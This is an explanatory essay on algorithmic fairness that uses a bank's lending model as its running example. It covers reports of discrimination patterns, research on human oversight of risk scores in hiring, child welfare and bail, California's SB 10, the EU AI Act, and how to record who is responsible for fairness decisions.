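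The same controls can make a dataset more biased. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from sex to marital status and from marital status to income, the gap between men and women in high incomes grew from 19 to 37 points. Two participants worried that a biased user might misuse the tool.

### Checks after removal

Whichever method the bank uses, its developers should search the new model for patterns again. If they trained with constraints, they should search at a lower threshold as well as the original one. Constrained training reduces fit only as much as the constraints require, so a removed pattern's score usually ends up right at the limit. In the lending model, the homeowner pattern scores 0.200, so a search at δ = 0.2 no longer reports it, but the credit officer might still want to know about it.

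The new list may also contain patterns that the old one didn't. Stronger data repair sometimes left COMPAS models with more patterns than weaker repair, so a further correction may not make the model fairer. Combining methods carries a similar risk. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, tested nine repairs and 50 combinations of them. On the Adult dataset, some larger combinations left a bigger accuracy gap between groups than smaller combinations did.

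A report that shows no discrimination patterns describes only the model. After the stricter correction, the lending model's estimate of the share of women among approved applicants is 33 per cent, but the share in the bank's files is still 20 per cent. The developers should therefore run the new model on real files that they kept out of training and count how many men and women it approves.

Domain experts should look at decisions on incomplete forms as well as complete ones. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5. Under the stricter correction, a woman who discloses only her sex and that she owns a home rises from 0.412 to 0.536, so the bank now approves her. A man who discloses only his sex and that he is a long-standing customer drops from 0.516 to 0.472, so the bank now refuses him. But no decision changes for anyone who fills in the whole form. Accuracy measured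 on complete forms would therefore be the same before and after the correction, which may partly explain why accuracy on COMPAS moved so little.

The bank also needs to compare, for each group, how many good borrowers the model refuses and how many bad ones it approves. It should use real repayment records, even if the training data were simulated, and correct any known faults in those records first. If removing the patterns helped women mainly by getting them loans that they then failed to repay, the credit officer may want to reconsider the removal.

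Finally, someone should record the expert's decisions. D-BIAS logs which arrows the user changed and which variables this affected. *FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns D-BIAS into a multiplayer game and adds a history of the players' changes. In the study, four groups of five people took roles such as employer and union representative, adjusted the arrows in the synthetic hiring data, and usually agreed to stop after about five rounds. *FairPlay* leaves out the D-BIAS charts of accuracy and bias, so a record of the group's agreement would need to include those results.

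A history of changes leaves out the reasons for them and any patterns the expert reviewed but kept. For each pattern, the bank should record its score, the number of people it covers, the threshold, the version of the data, and why the expert kept or removed it. If the expert accepts a 12-point gap for part-time workers because of evidence about repayment, the next reviewer can check whether that evidence still holds and whether the gap has grown.

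## How well people judge with fairness reports

Even if a bank records every decision its credit officer makes about a pattern, it may not know whether those decisions are good. The case for leaving them to experts depends on whether a report lets experts apply what they know, which researchers have begun to test.

However, participants in most of their experiments decide about one person at a time, such as a prisoner seeking parole, while the credit officer decides about a whole pattern of discrimination. The experiments are still relevant because both jobs require people to understand information about bias and act on it without relying on their own prejudices.

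### Can people read the report?

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension directly in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They worked with human-resources staff to design FairAware, a dashboard about a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows how the program treats each group on four measures of fairness. One compares the group's rate of suggestions with the average rate, much like a discrimination score with no other known facts. Another is the share of people whose result would change if, say, their sex were different. Users can weight the measures differently, and the dashboard combines them into one fairness score per group.

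The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases involving age, gender and language fluency, so they knew the right answers. They then recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers online. After a tutorial, each participant chose an attribute and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group.

Few of the others misread the scores. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute ("gender") instead of a group ("female"). Another 14 gave wrong answers, but only four of them picked the wrong group, and most of the other ten were too vague to count. Among people who clearly named a group, about nine in ten were right. The task was not hard, since the dashboard displays a score for every group and its home page shows the three groups that experience the most bias.

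Participants understood much less about what the scores meant. Their median result on a test about the measures and the overall score was 40 per cent before using the dashboard and 43 per cent afterwards. Neither test result predicted whether a participant would name the right group. Verheyden and colleagues describe time spent on the task as the only significant predictor, although the successful participants were also significantly younger. Longer use may help people find the answer, or careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

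The professionals did no better than the job seekers on any measure, and years of experience in human resources did not help them find the worst-off group. People who already knew about fairness measures were more likely to feel that they understood the dashboard (correlation 0.51), but they scored only slightly better on the test (0.20, not statistically significant). A bank that chose reviewers by how comfortable they felt with the statistics could therefore easily choose the wrong people.

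In another task, participants looked for a second attribute that might have influenced the bias they had found. The dashboard includes a causal diagram for this purpose, but only 10 of the 70 participants used it. That is a bad sign for pattern reports, because most of the credit officer's questions are about causes.

FairAware gave the professionals little chance to use what they know about their field. The candidates were invented and had no history, so nobody could explain a pattern by pointing out, for example, that two offices had kept their records differently. The participants were also asked only to find the group that fared worst, not to judge whether its treatment was wrong. The study therefore shows that experience in hiring doesn't help people read a dashboard, but such experience may still help them judge a real pattern.

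In *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (Tupakula and Shamsuddin, 2025), students and colleagues looked at red and blue dots on unlabelled plots and answered whether the two groups differed. They reported a difference more often when the plot was lopsided, but the wording of the question also affected their answers. A bank might likewise get different decisions if it asked "Should we remove this pattern?" instead of "Is this difference acceptable?"

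### Does a warning about bias change decisions?

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, none recruited as experts, to grant or deny parole based on profiles from COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias.

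The researchers simulated the AI, making its recommendations right half the time, and used a random number generator to produce the charts. This gave them control over what participants saw, but it meant neither the recommendations nor the charts could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the gap between accuracy on Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points to 11. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Only four of the eight decisions made alone concerned each race, so one extra mistake could move the gap by 25 points. The last column below shows the average gap that chance would produce if participants were right 60 per cent of the time for both races.

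| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Average gap by race | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60% | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 59% | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 points | 14 points |

The gap in each condition is no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues write that the unequal numbers made no significant difference in a simulation they ran beforehand. Even so, the gap fell by roughly as much as you would expect from asking people more questions, so the fall isn't good evidence that the charts changed how people treated Black and white candidates.

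They also report that the share of denials that were correct rose from 45 to 63 per cent. The lower figure is odd because half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right 60 per cent of the time overall must be right in more than half of their denials. Perhaps the calculation counted a zero whenever a participant denied parole to nobody in a group, which would happen most often when there were few decisions.

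The other results do not depend on the number of decisions in the same way. Participants agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without the charts and 57 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated the tool's ease of use at 65 out of 100 with the charts and 73 without them. Although they had watched a video explaining the chart, they identified the group it showed as disadvantaged only 60 per cent of the time.

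### Professionals with a discriminatory tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

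The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic problems and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more problems or returned more money.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest had a "fair" tool that left both out. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so users could see an applicant lose marks for being a woman.

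The professionals followed the generic tool as often as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic tool favoured men. The fair tool removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, because the professionals did not follow either tool very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. A slight influence in the same direction on every decision is evidently enough for a tool to pass on its bias.

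The payments make it harder to tell why the warning failed. Most participants would have earned more by always following their tool, whichever one they had, so even someone who fully understood the warning might have followed the tool for the money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving such guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

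A credit officer at the bank may interpret a pattern correctly and still keep it because removing it would cost money, and better charts would not prevent that.

### When the decision-maker is biased

Before the choices began, Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals which applicants they preferred. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool.

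In theory, making an algorithm fairer can make decisions less equal. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) analyses a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose men repay loans 5 percentage points more often than otherwise similar women, but a loan officer believes the difference is 20 points. The bank's model can give men and women either the same prediction or separate ones.

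If the model makes the decisions, the common prediction leaves no gap between men and women, and separate predictions leave a gap of 5 points. But suppose the officer decides, using the model's predictions to revise an earlier opinion. The common prediction gives the officer information about the average borrower but not about the difference between men and women. The officer may become more optimistic or pessimistic about everyone, but the officer's estimates for men and women stay 20 points apart.

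Separate predictions give the officer evidence about the difference. In the simplest version of Gillis and colleagues' model, the officer's new gap is, on average,

(σ² × believed gap + (n/2)τ² × true gap) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²).

Here n is the number of past borrowers behind the predictions, half of them women. The variance σ² measures how much individual outcomes differ, and τ² measures how unsure the officer was initially. The true gap gets more weight if there are more data or the officer was less sure. If the data get three times as much weight as the officer's initial opinion, the new gap is (20 + 3 × 5)/4 = 8.75 points.

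| Prediction | Gap if the model decides | Gap if the biased officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Same for men and women | 0 points | 20 points |
| Separate for men and women | 5 points | 8.75 points |

So a bank could remove a discrimination pattern from its model, pass the new predictions to loan officers, and see the gap return in their decisions. The argument assumes that the officers are mistaken and willing to learn. An officer who prefers lending to men would have no reason to change after seeing better figures.

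Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people to guess how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. Some saw averages for men and women combined, and others saw separate averages. Women had done better overall. Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages guessed that men and women had done about equally well.

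This fits the model's prediction, but the cause seems to be that participants misjudged how age and education relate to women's scores, rather than prejudice against women. When men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants with combined averages gave them similar scores. In that balanced comparison, separate averages increased the gap between men's and women's scores, in women's favour. These results, which Gillis and colleagues call preliminary, are a better reason to test the decisions people make with a model than to adopt a general rule about showing the model the applicant's sex.

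### Evidence from people doing their own jobs

The longest record of experts working with a risk score comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using a tool that scores the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. In a later paper with almost the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call decisions to reject these mistaken recommendations "corrective overrides".

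In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county. If staff had always followed the tool, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in their actual decisions was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes the irony that staff reduced the biases of a tool the county had wanted to use to reduce staff bias.

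A smaller gap does not prove that staff investigated the right families, since they could also have narrowed it by missing Black children in danger. Experience also seems to matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that newer workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. A bank may therefore find it harder to get independent judgement once nobody on its staff has lent money without a model.

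A later randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), had a better measure of whether children were safer. It covered teams of about five child-protection workers in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. For randomly chosen reported families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

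Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm. However, only 4 per cent of the children in the sample were Black, and the apparent narrowing of gaps in harm between groups was not statistically significant.

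The teams considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate on information it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating by score alone would have produced worse results, but they could not test this on a group of families, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

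Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, obtained verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing risk scores. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If credit officers read pattern reports the same way, they may argue over the largest discrimination scores and pass quickly over moderate ones that affect far more applicants.

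*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined gender in recruitment for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of CVs for candidates. For each vacancy, an AI system first offers them a list of 100, which they can use or skip. The table gives the rate at which women were chosen divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

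| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
| Recruiters' choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.88 |
| Recruiters' own searches when they skipped the list | 0.81 |

The recruiters' choices were closer to parity than the AI's top picks for the same vacancies. The candidates whom recruiters contacted were also closer to parity than those whose details they had only viewed, so Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. They also suggest that looking at the list improved recruiters' later searches. This is less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy.

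Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they were probably not correcting a gender gap they had noticed. The ratios also compare the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications, so a ratio nearer to 1 could mean less discrimination or a different view of who suits the job. Still, the recruiters moved the results towards parity without a fairness report, so a test of such a report would have to compare experts who have it with experts who don't.

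### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, and others require people to have discretion or "meaningful" input. Green objects that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.

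Some of that evidence shows people trusting algorithms too much. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges tend to trust algorithms too little. In several places they have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people overrule an algorithm therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions.

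Better algorithms may not solve the problem either. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters gained more from a lower-quality AI and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

Green also argues that oversight can do harm by making a bad tool seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The European experiment supports this worry. A bank that gave its staff the generic tool could truthfully say that professionals made every decision after being warned, but its lending would still have become more biased against women.

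The child-welfare trial is the best evidence against Green's broader pessimism, though Green acknowledges the earlier finding that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors. The teams in the trial had information that the score lacked, time to talk, and no obligation to follow the score. But judges also have information that a risk score lacks, so extra knowledge alone cannot explain why some people improve on an algorithm and others make matters worse. People's aims and incentives probably matter too, as the interviews with bankers and recruiters suggest.

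### From single cases to patterns

Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, and distinguishes it from institutional ways of governing algorithms. Reviewing a pattern report falls outside that definition. The credit officer has no applicant waiting and can spend a week asking the branches how they record defaults, whereas the child-welfare teams had only minutes for each family.

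The stakes of a single decision are higher, though. If a hundred loan officers review applications, some will be too harsh on part-time workers and others too lenient, so their mistakes will partly cancel out. When one officer misjudges a pattern, no other officer's judgement offsets the mistake, and the model repeats it thousands of times. For example, an officer who overestimates how often women default may be convinced by a weak explanation for the gap.

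Automation bias would also take a different form with a pattern report. Green distinguishes failing to act because a system gave no alert from following its advice despite contrary evidence. An officer could make the first mistake by assuming that a short list means a fair model, even though wrong labels and some proxies don't show up in the scores. The officer could make the second by removing a pattern because it is at the top of the list, even if it comes from ten unreliable records.

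None of these studies gave experts a pattern report and scored their decisions about what to remove. FairAware scored whether people could name the worst-off group. The D-BIAS study let volunteers remove causal links but did not score their choices against a real automatic method. The evidence that experts can use a pattern report well is therefore indirect.

Such an experiment would need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar problem with automation bias, which is that it is hard to show a reviewer has relied too much on the machine if nobody has agreed on the fair outcome. Researchers could partly solve this by planting errors. They could take reliable repayment records, apply a stricter definition of default at one branch, train a model on the altered records, and give credit officers its pattern report along with each branch's manual.

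Some entries would then come from the planted error and others from real differences in repayment. The researchers could count how many of each the officers recognised, and compare their results with those of officers who had only the files, people outside banking who had the same report, and a language model with access to the manuals. If the officers did no better than the outsiders, the case for relying on their expertise would be much weaker.

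Researchers can use planted errors to test only whether people find the source of a difference, not whether the bank should accept that difference. An experiment could still show how often officers disagree about accepting it, and whether they give the same answer when the disadvantaged group is men.

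## Who decides and who answers for the decision

Suppose the bank's credit officer finds that women in part-time work get fewer approvals because employers cut their hours more often and some of them have too little in savings to keep up their payments. Someone who has worked in lending is well placed to discover this. The bank still has to decide whether to refuse more of these women because of it. That depends on how much money the bank should risk to avoid adding to a disadvantage that other people created, which the officer can't determine from their training.

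The 2019 passage gives both jobs to the same person. The first job requires factual authority, which comes from knowing how the data arose. The second requires moral or political authority, meaning other people have reason to accept the decision even if they disagree with it.

### The expert's claim

Experts should still have some say in the second job, because people can't apply their values sensibly without knowing the options. Someone who doesn't realise that a bank could look at savings instead of working hours may think the bank has to choose between fairness and heavy losses. Some experts also have professional duties to the people they make decisions about. A doctor, for example, can lose the right to practise for disregarding a patient's interests.

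A credit officer works for the bank and owes much less to applicants. The professionals interviewed after the European hiring and lending experiment put their companies first. Public office doesn't remove such pressures. Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts about the risk scores they see before trial. The judges used the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressure of heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. An expert with full discretion could use a pattern report in the same way, citing only the entries that support a decision already made.

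### What affected people ask for

People affected by a decision have an obvious claim to a say in it, and they may know of harms that nobody at the bank has noticed. Researchers have usually asked them to choose from existing fairness measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) instead helped 18 people with no AI training write their own measures.

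The researchers trained a simple model on the German credit data, explained its features, and showed participants eight standard measures as examples. Each participant described what fairness meant to them and then, with a researcher's help, turned the description into a test a computer could run. The sessions averaged about 95 minutes and produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
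|---|---|---|
| One existing measure | 15 | Unskilled workers who are good risks get good ratings as often as other good risks |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 | Changing a person's sex never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
| New measure of outcomes | 6 | Among bad risks with shorter loans, foreign workers get good ratings as often as other people |
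| Rule about how the model works | 18 | Credit history counts for more than anything else, and sex and age count for nothing |

Thirteen participants wanted to protect people whom discrimination law does not usually single out, such as those with more than two dependants. One wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use these data typically protect only the young. Choices like these affect which patterns a report can include. If the bank's list of sensitive attributes leaves out "unskilled", the search will never measure what happens when an applicant discloses it. Affected people may therefore contribute more by helping to set up the search than by reading its results.

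Some of the criteria would do little for the participants who wrote them. Nine participants wanted the bank to leave features such as gender out of training, but proxies could still carry the same information. A model that ignores sex meets the first half of the combined criterion in the table, but it fails the second half if men and women differ in income or savings. Participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts afterwards, so they seem to have understood the explanations well. An expert could show such a group what a proposed rule would do to real applicants before anyone commits to it.

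Turning many people's wishes into one decision is much harder. Each participant worked separately, so nobody had to compromise. The researchers recruited them through a university, their average age was 31, and none had applied for a loan that this model would decide. Members of a real panel would also have a stake in the decision. Rejected part-time workers would gain from easier approval, while other borrowers might pay for any extra defaults through higher interest rates. A panel of rejected applicants would not include those borrowers.

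### Developers often decide by default

In many organisations, neither experts nor affected people make these choices. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. It found that developers often chose which facts about a person to use, and how to balance different kinds of error, without guidance from domain experts.

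These technical choices are also policy choices. In fraud detection, a false alarm can ruin an innocent person, while in a programme that offers help, missing someone in need may be worse. One developer told the researchers that the municipality had helped define the model's measures, but that two people on the developer's own team made the final selection. A manager relied on technical colleagues to judge when a model was good enough and called this "a bit of a grey area". An adviser asked what a correct fraud alert meant, since the person flagged might simply have been unable to fill in the forms. A caseworker would be more likely than a developer to be able to answer that.

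The interviewees said little about citizens. They mentioned developers 189 times and the people affected by the algorithms 22 times, which shows what they talked about but not who had power. One interviewee recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model, and saw this as "a general no to technology" rather than an answer to the question they were asked. But people can reasonably refuse a model altogether, and if officials treat every refusal as a misunderstanding, the consultation gives citizens no real say.

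The study is small, covers one country and is two years old, so practice may have improved. Its findings fit with earlier Dutch research cited by Dankloff and colleagues. In that 2022 work, Fest, Wieringa and Wagner found that public-sector data professionals did not feel competent to apply ethical and legal frameworks, yet had too much discretion over decisions at the core of public policy. Luo and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that AI experts or regulators typically assess fairness by criteria they choose themselves. They add that legal requirements or an organisation's habits often determine which measure a team uses.

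Private suppliers can move the decision further from public control. *Privatizing Sentencing*, a law review article on tools that predict reoffending, argues that American statutes let private actors use government power with little public oversight. Even a tool that only advises can change policy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) found that seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight in simulated government decisions. If officials respond the same way, a court could become stricter without any legislature debating the change.

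### How California divided the decision

Public bodies have a claim to decide that experts and a panel of applicants lack, because voters can remove the politicians responsible and a single rule can treat everyone alike. But a legislature can pass a law on fairness and still leave the hardest decision to someone else.

*The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) examines California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), passed in August 2018. The law would have abolished money bail, the system in which people pay to leave jail before trial. Judges would have relied on risk scores instead. The law and its draft rules divided decision-making between the state and its 58 counties.

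| Decision | Who would have made it |
|---|---|
| Which tools courts may use | Judicial Council, the state courts' policymaking body |
| Which scores count as low, medium or high risk | Panel of experts and judicial officers chosen by the council |
| Which approved tool to use in a county | County court |
| Whether research suggests the tool is unfair by race, ethnicity, gender or income | County court |
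| Which medium-risk people staff may release | County court, within state rules |
| Whether to detain a particular person | Judge |

No one listed in the table had to define "unfair". County courts would have had to consult the research, but researchers disagree about how to define it, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The digital-rights group EFF complained that the law contained no procedures to protect against discriminatory outcomes.

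A 2019 bill in Idaho did include a definition, which required a tool to predict successfully at the same rate for protected classes as for other people and to have balanced error rates. If the first condition means that a high-risk label must be equally reliable for every group, Chouldechova's equation shows that no realistic tool could meet both conditions where groups reoffend at different rates. A legislature that sets the definition in advance therefore needs technical advice as much as a court does.

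Whether a tool looks fair can also depend on who checks it. Solow-Niederman and colleagues discuss Simpson's paradox, the effect behind the Berkeley admissions figures, in which combining groups creates, hides or reverses a difference. Suppose that a state has two counties:

| | White defendants | Share rated high-risk | Black defendants | Share rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North county | 300 | 10% | 600 | 20% |
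| South county | 600 | 40% | 300 | 50% |
| Whole state | 900 | 30% | 900 | 30% |

A legislature partly determines what a check for racial gaps will find when it assigns the check to the state or to the counties. For example, a state council could find no gap between Black and white defendants even though each county court finds a gap of 10 percentage points. A pattern report would then show no effect of disclosing race unless the county was already known.

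Where arrest rates and populations differ between counties, a single cut-off for "high risk" also leads courts to detain different proportions of each racial group, although nobody chose that result. SB 10 did not specify whether the panel could set a separate cut-off for each county. An earlier version would have let a state agency choose one tool for all of California, but legislators dropped the agency after the state's chief probation officers objected to the loss of local control. Solow-Niederman and colleagues argue that too many layers of discretion are likely to cause trouble whichever tool the courts use.

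SB 10 never took effect. Bail companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 Californians rejected the law by 56 per cent to 44. Money bail remained, but the use of risk scores still spread. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), all 58 county courts used them in the year to June 2025, and local programmes produced about 191,000 risk reports. The legislature had funded pilot projects through the 2019 budget and later paid for programmes across the state. Elected politicians approved the spending, but voters in the referendum could not decide on the scores separately from bail.

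Each court now chooses its own tool. Thirty-seven counties use, or are moving to, the Public Safety Assessment. They say they chose it because it needs no interview and reduces staff workload, which are sensible reasons but unrelated to fairness. Another law, SB 36, requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page. The council must also publish an annual report that examines possible bias.

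In *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), the council told legislators that no two pilot counties faced the same challenges and that each would have to develop its own strategy. Choi and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for software, in which a central body supplies evidence and people who know local conditions decide how to respond. For the counties, this arrangement works only if someone can hold a county accountable when it fails to act.

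### What the law now asks

The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a European bank that does it will eventually have to meet the duties the European Commission lists for high-risk systems, including good-quality data to reduce the risk of discrimination, logs of the system's activity, detailed documentation and human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer, moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint the necessary supervisory authorities.

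The act requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to examine training data for bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own model has both duties. If it buys a model, the supplier's staff may be the only people who look for discrimination patterns, although the bank's credit officer knows more about its borrowers. The oversight duty mainly requires people who can interpret and override the system's output while it is in use, so a bank could meet it without having anyone review discrimination patterns.

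A new provision, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to process especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The first condition in *Art. 4a AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Sex and age are not in this sensitive category, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them.

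American law is moving in the other direction. Its disparate-impact doctrine, the counterpart to Europe's rules on indirect discrimination, applies even if nobody intended to discriminate. In employment law, a rule that serves a real business need can still be unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, which an executive order cannot repeal. In lending, the doctrine has rested on regulation rather than on the explicit wording of the credit discrimination statute, so a regulator can withdraw it without Congress, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to do in November 2025.

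A bank's legal duties affect whether it wants a pattern report at all. Removing every pattern from the COMPAS model barely reduced its accuracy, and a similar result at a bank could be evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed. If the law requires such alternatives, a bank has a reason to search for them, but also a reason to fear that a claimant could use the results against it. Otherwise, whether it searches depends on its own policy.

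### A record that identifies who is responsible

An organisation can involve many people in a decision and still have nobody who answers for it. The bank's managers might blame the credit officer who reviewed the patterns, the officer might blame the developers who set the threshold, and the developers might blame the managers who approved the model. Dankloff and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", and often found it unclear who made the final decision.

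A record can prevent this by naming the person responsible for each step. Besides the evidence behind an entry, it should separate factual findings from the choice about what to accept. For the pattern on part-time work, the bank's record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the search | Sex, age and ethnicity, with number of dependants added at applicants' request | Head of lending |
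| Finding | Women in part-time work miss more payments after cuts in their hours | Credit officer |
| Remaining doubt | No repayment records for refused applicants | Credit officer |
| Consultation | Four of six panel members wanted the gap removed, and two feared higher interest rates | Manager who ran the panel |
| Alternatives tested | Using savings instead of working hours cuts the gap from 12 points to 5, with slightly more defaults | Lead developer |
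| Choice and reason | Use savings and accept the remaining gap, because closing it would lead to many more defaults | Named director |
| Review | In a year, or sooner if the gap exceeds 8 points | Named director |

Different people need to sign the finding and the choice because the two can be wrong in different ways. If the missed payments turn out to be a bookkeeping error, the credit officer should explain why nobody noticed. If the figures are right but a gap of 5 points is indefensible, the director should answer for the choice and should not be able to present it as a technical result.

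The record also has to reach people who can act on it. The documentation that the AI Act requires is meant for public authorities. A refused applicant needs a shorter document explaining which differences the bank knowingly accepts, why it accepts them and how to object. However, applicants can learn from a published discrimination pattern which boxes to leave blank. The bank could therefore describe the accepted differences in general terms and give the full entries to its regulator. It should also appoint someone outside the team that built the model, with the power to reopen an entry when a complaint reveals something the credit officer did not know.
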